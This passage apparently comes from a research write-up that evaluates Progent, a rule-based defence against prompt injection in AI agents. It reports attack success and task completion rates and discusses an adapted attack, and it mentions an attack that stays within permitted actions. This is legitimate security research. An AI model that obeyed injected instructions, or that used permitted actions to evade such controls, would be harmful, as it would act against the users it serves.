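| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent reduced the average attack success rate to about a sixth of its original level, and the adapted attack did not raise it. But the agent completed 40% fewer tasks, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. The drop in completed tasks varied widely between tests. In the banking tests, Progent stopped most attacks without reducing the number of completed tasks. In the workspace tests, it halved the number of completed tasks with no measured gain in security, because no attack had worked without it.

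The loss of usefulness might be smaller with a better model, since a weak model may write poor rules. CaMeL lost seven percentage points with OpenAI's more capable o3, which is consistent with this, though the defences and tests were different.

The adapted attack's low success rate is weaker evidence for Progent than it looks. The researchers suspect that their polite wording made the agent itself less likely to obey the injection, so the attack may have failed before Progent had to stop it. They tried only one adapted attack and did not optimise its text automatically. They also build security tools of this type, although they are open about these limits. Next, they most want to test an attack that uses only actions the rules already permit, as ZombieAgent did when it opened addresses without changing them.
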